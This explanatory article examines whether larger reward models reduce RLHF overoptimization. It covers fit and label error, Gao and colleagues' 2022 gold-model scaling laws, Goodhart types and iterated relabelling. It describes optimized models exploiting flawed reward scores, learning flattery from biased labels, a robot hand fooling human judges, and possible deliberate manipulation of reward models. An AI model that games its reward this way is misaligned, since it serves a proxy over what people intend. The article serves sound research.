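# Do larger reward models reduce overoptimization, or only the part caused by limited capacity?

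## Reward models and the two errors that optimization can exploit

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Companies that build language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, train reward models on human judgements and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit it with a central part in systems such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. Because the score is only an estimate of quality, a language model optimized hard enough for it drifts towards answers that score well but are not good. Larger reward models reduce this problem, but by how much depends on where the errors in the score come from.

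### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or grade one on a scale, so developers mostly collect comparisons. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another model, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The user preferred GPT-4's answer.

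The usual way to turn such votes into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

probability that a labeller prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the reward of an answer. Two answers with equal rewards split the votes evenly, an answer one unit ahead wins 73% of the time, and an answer two units ahead wins 88%. To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice. This is logistic regression on the difference in rewards. If the reward model puts the preferred answer one unit ahead, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If it puts that answer one unit behind, the loss is 1.31, and the training step raises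 that answer's reward relative to the other's.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change it (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own. Votes also don't record why an answer was preferred. The preferred answer about South Africa was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the loss on that comparison falls whichever of these features the reward model learns to reward.

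If labellers voted on every pair many times, the share of votes for each answer would settle. The label target is the scoring rule that matches those shares. When 73% of votes go to A over B, the label target scores A one unit higher than B, whether or not A is the better answer.

### Optimizing against the score

The score that the trained reward model gives, and that developers then optimize, is the proxy reward. The simplest way to optimize it is best-of-n: draw n answers from the language model and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The language model itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters instead, over many rounds of generating answers, scoring them and making high-scoring ones more likely. Its usual objective is

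average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the price of moving away. To compute the KL divergence, one draws answers from the optimized model, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the optimized model divided by its probability under the starting model, and averages. The result is zero when the two models coincide and grows as the optimized model concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. Zhao derives the exact optimum of this objective: multiply the starting probability of every answer by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer that the reward model overrates by β thus gains a factor of about 2.7 in its odds against a correctly rated answer. The source of the overrating makes no difference.

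For best-of-n, researchers commonly compute the KL divergence as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound and can be far above the true divergence. If there are only two possible answers, each equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however large n is. The formula is close to the true value when every possible answer is improbable, as is normal for long texts. It gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

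Limiting KL divergence also limits how much optimization can achieve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that if rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, optimization with KL divergence limited to K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning increases KL divergence far more than best-of-n does for a similar improvement, and they advise against using it to compare different methods. It works well for measuring how far optimization has gone within a single method.

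Overoptimization means going so far along that scale that the proxy reward keeps rising while the reward behind it stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues systematically measured this effect and how it depends on reward model size. The reward behind the proxy could be either the label target or the intended reward, which is how good an answer really is by the standard that the developers wanted the labels to capture.

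### Fit error and label error

The total error of a proxy is the sum of two differences:

proxy reward − intended reward = (proxy reward − label target) + (label target − intended reward)

The first bracket is the fit error, and the second is the label error. Gao and colleagues name both as sources of overoptimization and state that their set-up captures only the first. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, also lists two separate problems. Reward models can fail to generalize even from correctly labelled data, and labels record human approval rather than human benefit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, instead combine the two errors into a single "proxy gap", the intended reward minus the proxy reward. This is enough to describe how a language model exploits a flawed score,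 but the gap can shrink when either error does, so it doesn't help determine which one a larger reward model fixes.

Fit error has several causes that call for different remedies. A reward model may be too small or too simple to represent the label target. This approximation error is the part that more parameters address directly. Estimation error occurs because the labels are finite, so the reward model partly fits chance patterns in the sample. More comparisons of the same kind reduce it.

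Coverage error is the fit error on kinds of answers that were rare in the comparison data. Labellers normally compare answers from the starting model. Optimization then changes the language model's answers, so the reward model must score answers unlike those it was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that standard training may miss the best attainable language model even with unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers, because the reward-model parameters that best fit those answers are generally not the ones that best fit the new answers. The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. It would not apply to a sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited data, so size may help with coverage as well. In practice, though, the data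 are limited and unusual answers get few labels or none.

The direct remedy for coverage error is to collect new comparisons between answers from the current language model. Ackermann and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no new labels. They reweight the old comparisons, giving a pair more weight the more likely the current model is to produce it relative to the starting model. This method beat standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

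Dividing the problem into "limited capacity" and "bad labels" leaves out coverage error. A very large reward model trained on flawless votes can still wrongly score a kind of answer that nobody ever compared. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better without limit. The labellers made no mistake, and they would have voted against a bloated answer if they had seen one. A few such votes would correct the reward model. If the labellers themselves like bloated answers, the optimized language model ends up equally long-winded, but more votes from the same people would only reinforce the error.

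Errors among the highest-scoring answers do far more damage than errors elsewhere, because best-of-1,000 sampling picks from roughly the top 0.1% of answers by proxy reward. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) models a proxy that ranks the best few per cent of answers in reverse order and all the others correctly. With this proxy, performance can look acceptable at small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. The starting model also seldom gives the highest-scoring answers, so comparisons are scarcest there. A reward model can therefore predict votes accurately on average and still be a poor target for optimization.

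### Noise and bias in the labels

Label error divides into noise and bias. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of noise in which the same person, through tiredness or distraction, marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true on one occasion and false on another. Such errors go in both directions and average out over many comparisons. They pull vote shares towards one half, but the better answer still wins. If labellers press the wrong button one time in ten, a 90% majority appears as 82%.

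Label bias occurs, for example, when labellers skim two answers and assume the longer one is more thorough. They err in the same direction, so collecting more votes does not correct the error. Careful labelling does not always prevent such bias. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because both movements looked the same on the screen.

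A labeller's personal quirk can end up as either. If one labeller likes bullet points and another dislikes them, their preferences roughly cancel, but if most of the workforce likes them, the preference enters the label target. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same distinction in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* for the effects of stress on labellers, which they propose as a hypothesis to test. Independent effects centred on zero behave like noise and average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if the labellers never influence one another.

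Votes alone cannot reveal a bias that all labellers share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for labellers who favour some attribute of an answer, such as its length. If every labeller's bias were lower by some amount and the true reward of the attribute were higher by the same amount, the probability of every vote would be the same. Separating the bias from the true reward therefore requires outside information. Ferrara and colleagues also simulated labellers who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of names, and trained a language model on the votes by direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model. The model initially split evenly between the kinds of names, but after training it chose the favoured kind with probability 0.96.

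High agreement between labellers doesn't rule out errors in their labels either, because a shared bias would raise the agreement rate. A low rate may reflect noise or real differences of opinion. The 2023 survey cites agreement rates of 63% to 77%, among labellers and between labellers and researchers.

### A worked example

Suppose the intended reward of a language model's answers to a prompt has variance 1. The proxy reward adds label bias with variance 0.25 and fit error with variance 1. If all three are independent and normally distributed around zero, the proxy reward has variance 2.25 and standard deviation 1.5. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 1,000 raises the proxy reward by about 4.86 on average.

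Only part of that gain is in the intended reward. Gao and colleagues prove that when someone selects on a sum of independent normal quantities, each contributes to the gain in proportion to its variance. The intended reward therefore accounts for 1/2.25 of the 4.86, and the label target (intended reward plus label bias) accounts for 1.25/2.25. The second column of the table shows the same calculation for a reward model that reproduces the label target perfectly.

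| Average gain from best-of-1,000 | Fit error with variance 1 | No fit error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 4.86 | 3.62 |
| Label target | 2.70 | 3.62 |
| Intended reward | 2.16 | 2.90 |
| Gap between proxy and label target | 2.16 | 0 |
| Gap between label target and intended reward | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Removing the fit error improves the intended reward by about a third, and the proxy gain no longer exceeds the gain on the label target. But the gap between the label target and the intended reward widens. Bias accounts for a fifth of the variance of the label target in both columns, and so for a fifth of the gain on it. That gain is larger with the better reward model, which is better at identifying answers that score well on the label target. Correcting the labels also helps more once the fit error is gone. With fit error, removing the bias would raise the intended gain from 2.16 to 2.29.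 Without it, the increase would be from 2.90 to 3.24. The KL divergence is about 5.9 nats throughout, so it can't be used to tell which error is present.

In the example, which assumes independent normal errors, the intended reward always rises with the proxy reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues, however, saw the intended reward fall, and concluded that some other mechanism must be involved. They attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the training distribution, that is, to coverage error. The normal distribution is still a reasonable first approximation. Aouad and colleagues derived a law from a model of choosing among normally distributed answers, and the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments with real reward models.

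The independence assumption matters more, because fit error and label error can cancel. If a reward model learns everything in the labels except their bias, its fit error is the bias with the sign reversed. Its proxy reward then equals the intended reward, and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 on every measure. This is the best possible result for the intended reward. But a faithful copy of the labels gains 3.62 on the label target, so an experiment that treated the labels as the truth would rank the better reward model lower.

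Many experiments treat the labels as the truth. Human votes are expensive, so researchers often use a large existing reward model to label the data, then judge the outcome by that same model's score, called the gold reward. Because the labels and the standard of success come from the same model, they match except for any noise the researchers add, and the setup rules out label bias. For each experiment, we therefore need to ask which error shrinks as the reward model grows, its error in predicting the labels or the bias in the labels themselves, and whether the experiment could have detected a change in the other.

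## The 2022 OpenAI experiment with a gold reward model

Measuring overoptimization with human judges takes many votes, because the effects are small and fitting a curve requires many points. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a large reward model to label the comparisons and supply the gold reward. They could then train many smaller reward models and measure how much optimization against each one it took for the gold reward to fall.

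### The set-up

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model, already trained to imitate human-written answers, generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The answer with the higher gold reward was always labeled as preferred, however small the margin. Drawing the labels at random had given noisier results. The team produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% to test how well each new reward model predicted labels it hadn't seen.

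The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000 comparisons. They dropped two smaller proxies that did little better than guessing. The gold model, the proxies and the language model all used OpenAI's GPT-3 design, which affects how to interpret the results.

These labels record only which answer won, so a proxy can learn the gold model's ranking from them but not its scale. After the experiments, Gao and colleagues multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant that brought its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's. They also shifted all scores so that the starting model's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 thus means one standard deviation better than the starting model's average answer. These adjustments don't change which answer best-of-n selects.

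For reinforcement learning, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the language model in small steps. In all but one set of runs, they did not penalize KL divergence, so the objective itself did not keep the language model close to its starting point.

For best-of-n, the experiment used up to 60,000 answers per prompt. OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes how to use one large batch of answers to estimate the average gold reward for every smaller n as well. The method sorts the batch by proxy reward, calculates how often each answer would have the highest proxy reward in a random subset of size n, and averages the gold rewards with those frequencies as weights. In a batch of three with n = 2, the top answer has the higher proxy reward in two of the three possible pairs, and the middle answer has it in the third.

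The usual formula may slightly overestimate the KL divergence of best-of-n at n = 60,000. The error bound that Beirami and colleagues proved guarantees the formula's accuracy there only if every answer has a probability far below one in seven billion, and a two-word answer might be too likely to meet this condition.

### Two fitted laws and their peaks

The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization continued. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the curves:

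gold reward under best-of-n = d(α − βd)

gold reward under reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β the later decline. Both are fitted numbers that depend on the method and the reward model. This β is unrelated to the coefficient on KL divergence in the reinforcement learning objective. The square root of KL divergence is a natural scale because it also appears in the limit on gains for normally distributed rewards.

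The team chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, the results matched the formula's predictions. For reinforcement learning, they checked only whether a formula fitted to the early part of a run also described the rest.

The reinforcement learning formula is also known to have an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting model. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d required a third fitted number, and the best-fitting exponents were so small that the result was nearly the same as the logarithm. The choice of a logarithm is therefore empirical rather than derived from theory. The proxy reward was harder to describe than the gold reward. It seemed to grow roughly in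 proportion to d at large distances, but a straight line fitted it poorly.

The peaks follow from the formulas by calculus. For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β.

The gold reward is back at its starting level at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. Beyond that, the chosen answers are worse on average than the starting model's. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold reward, but that is where the maximum occurs, not how high it is.)

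For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd.

The gold reward returns to its starting level at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

To see what a smaller β buys, take α = 1 and let β fall from 0.2 to 0.1 in best-of-n. These values are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. The peak moves from d = 2.5 to d = 5, and its height doubles from 1.25 to 2.5. How much of this a developer would notice depends on n:

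| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence in nats | Gold reward, β = 0.2 | Gold reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

With ten answers per prompt, the better reward model gains only about 15% more than the worse one. With 60,000 it gains 86% more, because the worse one peaks at about 1,400 answers. The better one would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach its peak, so best-of-n would not reveal its overoptimization in practice, although the formula still predicts a decline after that peak.

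Under reinforcement learning, the peak depends on β through an exponential, so it is more sensitive to β than the best-of-n peak is. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the reinforcement learning peak from 1.36 to 1.79, or by about a third. The same one-fifth cut would raise a best-of-n peak by a quarter.

### What more parameters and more data changed

With the language model and the 90,000 comparisons held fixed, β fell smoothly under both methods as the reward model grew. The trend was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered β by about the same amount. It can't continue indefinitely, because β would eventually become negative. It covers only reward models between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so we can't use it to predict what a reward model of unlimited size would do.

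Under best-of-n, α also changed smoothly with reward model size. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every reward model, so larger reward models helped only through β. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, which comes early in a reinforcement learning run, log d is zero and the formula gives a gold reward of α whatever the reward model's size. On this fit, a larger reward model helps only as optimization continues past that point.

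Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train a 12-million-parameter reward model, and for best-of-n they tried every combination of model size and data size. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. But α and β changed less regularly with data size than with model size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for them. Aouad and colleagues proposed a law for data size in 2026.

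Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not pass the threshold substantially earlier, although a larger pretrained model might be expected to need fewer labels to start improving. This finding contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results, and the team said it could be an artefact of this set-up.

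The researchers also checked whether the small datasets gave the reward models too few training steps. A reward model that guesses has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons takes as many steps as four passes through 2,000, but it brought the loss to 0.655. The gold reward after optimization also rose substantially with new comparisons, but not with extra passes. The small datasets therefore lacked information, which caused estimation error that neither extra training nor extra parameters made up for near the threshold.

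Size and data may both matter only because they improve the reward model's fit to the labels. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They plotted held-out loss against the gold reward at n = 1,000 and found what they called weak evidence for this hypothesis.

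Later results count against the hypothesis, at least for individual reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on identical data with different random seeds. Their held-out losses differed slightly, and only the model with the highest loss did not overoptimize. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. Accuracy, the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how much of the attainable gain best-of-n achieved, and 0.61 with how much PPO achieved. Reward models with similar accuracy still differed widely in overoptimization.

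These findings are compatible with the 2022 plot because most of its points were averages over several training runs. Held-out loss may predict how well reward models of a given size and dataset perform on average, but predict much less well how a developer's particular model will perform.

The general trends with size and data seem to hold beyond OpenAI's models. Coste and colleagues reproduced them qualitatively with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They had to flip 25% of the labels to make the decline in gold score visible within their best-of-n budget of 12,500 answers.

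Gao and colleagues also tested whether a larger language model would exploit a reward model faster. They optimized language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger one started from better answers and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. This suggests that larger language models don't exploit a reward model faster, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

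In the one set of runs with a KL penalty, the penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping early. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two. The team warned that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A reader of the forum post about the paper pointed out that the result can't hold for every reward model. A very large proxy trained on a great deal of data would closely approximate the gold model, so a higher proxy reward would have to mean a higher gold reward. By the same reasoning, a proxy that reproduced the gold model exactly would show no overoptimization at all in this experiment.

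### Reading α as noise and β as unfamiliar answers

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways this happens into four kinds, and Gao and colleagues used two of them to interpret their coefficients.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" linked α, the initial slope of the gold reward, to "regressional" Goodhart, which is selection on noise. The labels contained no random mistakes, so the noise here is the part of the proxy's error that is unrelated to the gold reward. Suppose the proxy reward rises by 2 for each unit of d and the gold reward at first rises by 1. Half of the apparent gain comes from picking answers that the proxy overrates. The gap between the slope of the proxy reward and α measures this loss. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, optimizing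 against a perfect reward model could gain at most about 1.41 per unit of d, and α = 1 would correspond to noise with the same variance as the gold reward.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline, and most of β, to "extremal" Goodhart, since well-behaved noise only slows the gain. Extremal Goodhart here means coverage error on unfamiliar answers. On this reading, β falls with size because larger reward models judge unfamiliar answers better, even though they were given no labels for such answers.

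The other two kinds are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality without causing it, as length may correlate with informativeness. The researchers expected it to look much like noise in their data. Adversarial Goodhart would require a language model that deliberately manipulates the reward model. They thought their models were too weak for that, and warned that the scaling laws might break down for models capable of it.

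Two coefficients that describe a curve well need not correspond to two mechanisms, although this reading is attractive because it gives each coefficient a cause. When the paper's first author posted about it on a forum under the name leogao, one commenter saw no reason why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly. leogao replied that noise satisfying the assumptions of the paper's proof can be separated cleanly, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry".

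*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) strengthens the objection with a theorem about errors that are independent of true quality, as in the regressional case, but heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. It proves that as selection on the score becomes ever stricter, the average true reward returns to its starting level. This happens because strong selection picks the few answers that owe their enormous scores to error alone, and their true quality is only average. Noise alone can therefore undo the gain, even when no answer is unfamiliar to the reward model. If the error is independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, the true reward keeps rising.

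That mechanism may not explain the 2022 result. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Independent noise also can't lower the true reward below its starting value, whereas the best-of-n formula predicts that it falls below that value when d exceeds α/β. Coverage error remains the more plausible explanation of the decline, though it could also lower α if the proxy already misjudges some of the answers that mild optimization favours.

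Under reinforcement learning, the interpretation of α is weaker still, because α in that formula is the gold reward at d = 1 rather than a slope. The location of that point depends on the unit of KL divergence, which here is nats. In bits, the same curves would give values of α that shift slightly with reward model size. A constant α also doesn't imply constant noise, because the noise is the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward, and that slope may change with size. In the main text of the 2023 conference version, Gao and colleagues kept their interpretation of α but omitted the one for β.

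### The prediction for repeated relabelling

Gao and colleagues used the reinforcement learning law to estimate how much fresh labels for the optimized model's answers would help. Suppose developers train the language model in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, and every round moves it a distance d/k. One round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so all k rounds together gain

d(α − β log d + β log k).

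Over the same total distance d, k rounds gain βd log k more than a single round. Relabelling thus offsets part of the loss in the β term and leaves α unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round to the peak at d = 2.7 gains 1.36, while four rounds over the same distance gain 3.24.

The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that α and β stay the same in every round. The first assumption had some support, since KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, which makes d grow steadily. The second is doubtful, because if it held, developers could stop each round at its peak and gain another 1.36 each time, indefinitely. The paper says that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

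Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the procedure for four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplying new labels each time. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, as predicted, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best results came from training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons of all rounds and restarting the language model from its original state. Continuing from the previous round's language model is closer to what the formula assumes, but it did worse, and a language model that had overoptimized in one round was hard to correct in the next. Because each round ran for a fixed number of steps, the experiment didn't test stopping at the peak. A 160-million-parameter proxy did better than a 70-million-parameter one throughout.

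In this test, too, the gold model both labelled the answers and scored the outcome, so fresh labels could correct the proxy's errors on unfamiliar answers but not any errors in the gold model itself.

### Why label error could not appear

The gold model both determined the labels and represented the intended reward, so label error was zero by construction and the 2022 curves measure only fit error.

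If someone had secretly added a bonus to the gold model's score for every answer that opens with a compliment, the labels would have favoured flattery, and the proxies would have learned to reward it. The optimized language model would then have flattered its users, and the gold reward would have risen. Nothing in α, β or the held-out loss would have revealed the bonus. Larger reward models would probably have copied the bonus more accurately, and their results would have been better partly for that reason.

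One example in the paper shows such an error. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" lists the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selects as n grows. At n = 10 it selects "A sponge", the traditional solution, with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it selects a description of a tornado, which has a higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. This is overoptimization as the experiment defines it. At n = 30,000 the selected answer calls a pothole "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", and its gold reward is 0.55, above that of the sponge. Most people would surely prefer the sponge. If this pair had been among the comparisons, the label would have favoured the pothole, and a proxy that disagreed would have counted as wrong. The paper notes that individual questions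 don't follow the clean average trend, but this one shows a kind of mistake that the gold reward doesn't detect.

The proxy and gold models share the GPT-3 design, and reward models with similar design and training may overrate the same answers. The gap between proxy and gold scores doesn't reveal these shared errors. In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues added that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model's size. Their largest proxy was half that size. Some of the decline in β may therefore reflect the proxy's growing resemblance to the gold model rather than an improvement in judging answers. Separating the two explanations requires a judge other than the gold model, such as human raters.

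OpenAI had already acknowledged in the April 2022 post that human preferences can fail to measure what we care about, but had set the issue aside. In their limitations section, Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of the work is that it doesn't include any mismatch between labels and human intent. Such a mismatch includes both mundane cases, where labellers choose an answer that only appears to match their intent, and much harder philosophical ones. In the forum post, leogao wrote that this mismatch "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system an objective that captures what people want.

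A commenter suggested that regularization, which keeps a reward model simple, might be a general remedy, and leogao answered that it probably helps a lot but fails if the simplest way to generalize from the data is bad or the data are faulty. leogao also distinguished three gaps in RLHF. The reward model is less valid on answers unlike its training data (coverage error), it doesn't capture the data perfectly (approximation and estimation error), and the data don't perfectly reflect what people intend (label error). The experiment varied the reward model's size and data, which affect the first two gaps, and held label error at zero.

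## More preference data and random label mistakes

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the highest gold reward that optimization reaches grows roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They derived this law from a simplified model of choosing among answers, then tested it on real reward models.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

In the simplified model, every possible answer has a reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of these answers relevant. A developer sees M comparisons and picks a relevant answer, moving at most a KL divergence of K from a starting model that knows nothing about the rewards. The theorem says that the average gain in reward is at most

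σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof derives two separate limits, and the smaller one applies.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. The starting model's choices have an average gain of zero. A KL shift of K can raise that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, by a standard inequality. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Because rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, so picking an answer that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. The developer can at best find the best relevant answer among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant, and the expected maximum of N independent normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option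 of picking an answer that wasn't compared.

This second limit applies to any use of the labels, so a larger proxy cannot raise it within the model. It also grows very slowly. The table shows the limit in standard deviations, assuming an unlimited KL budget.

| Comparisons (M) | Every answer relevant (p = 1) | One answer in 100 relevant (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 3.26 |
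| 300,000 | 5.16 | 4.17 |
| 1 trillion | 7.53 | 6.89 |

Doubling the limit requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power. With p = 1, doubling the limit for 600 comparisons requires about a trillion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a method that comes close to the limit. The developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which reveals their full ranking. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}), within a factor of √2 of the limit. They conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, the number of answers worth drawing then grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

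The theorem limits how high true reward can peak but doesn't predict the decline that follows. The proxy in the proof gives an average score to every answer missing from the comparisons, so further optimization against it neither helps nor hurts. A neural reward model instead estimates a score for each of these answers, and optimization can find the ones it overrates.

The KL half of the result assumes normally distributed rewards. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the best possible gain for any reward distribution. It equals the KL penalty coefficient multiplied by the sum of the KL divergences between the starting and optimized models in both directions. For normal rewards this reduces to σ√(2K). The gold rewards that Aouad and colleagues plotted for four test prompts were all skewed towards low values, so the normal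 formula is only an approximation for those prompts.

### Testing the law on real reward models

The gold model in the experiment was a 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so proxy and gold model were less closely related than in the 2022 experiment. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers split each prompt's answers into 300 pairs and increased M by adding prompts, from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000. The law therefore describes the value of labelling more prompts, which may differ from the value of labelling more answers to the same ones.

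For each of ten dataset sizes M, the team ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They then fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to these rewards, with a and b as free constants. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to √M and 57.1% for growth proportional to M. The results were similar when the team replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates ideal reinforcement learning.

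A curve in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, so this test hardly distinguishes it from the curve in √(log M). With error-free labels, however, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies. The choice makes only a moderate difference to predictions, and under both curves extra comparisons soon bring small returns. If the curves agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, a further thousandfold increase in data would add 85% of the gain seen over that range under √(log M) and 111% under log M.

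The good fit supports the shape of the law but doesn't test the ceiling, because a and b can take any values and the researchers fitted them separately for each proxy size. The curve could keep its shape even if a larger proxy gained more from the same labels.

### When answers share features

The claim that size can't raise the ceiling assumes that rewards are independent, which was not true in the experiment. The test prompts were not in the training data, so the labellers had compared none of the test answers. If the rewards had been independent, the labels would have been useless on these prompts and the gain would have been zero. The proxies still led to better answers because features such as a correct calculation or a clear explanation matter across many prompts.

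Aouad and colleagues loosely account for this with p, which they describe as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts. But p is fixed in their theorem. In practice, how far a comparison generalizes depends on what the reward model learned in pretraining, and a larger model may have learned more. In the 2022 data sweep, larger reward models generally improved faster with more comparisons, as one would expect if they generalized better.

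Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the opposite extreme, in which the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Every comparison helps to estimate the same d weights, which also apply to new answers. With suitable data and a cautious proxy, the shortfall from the best available answer shrinks roughly as √(d/M), where M is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

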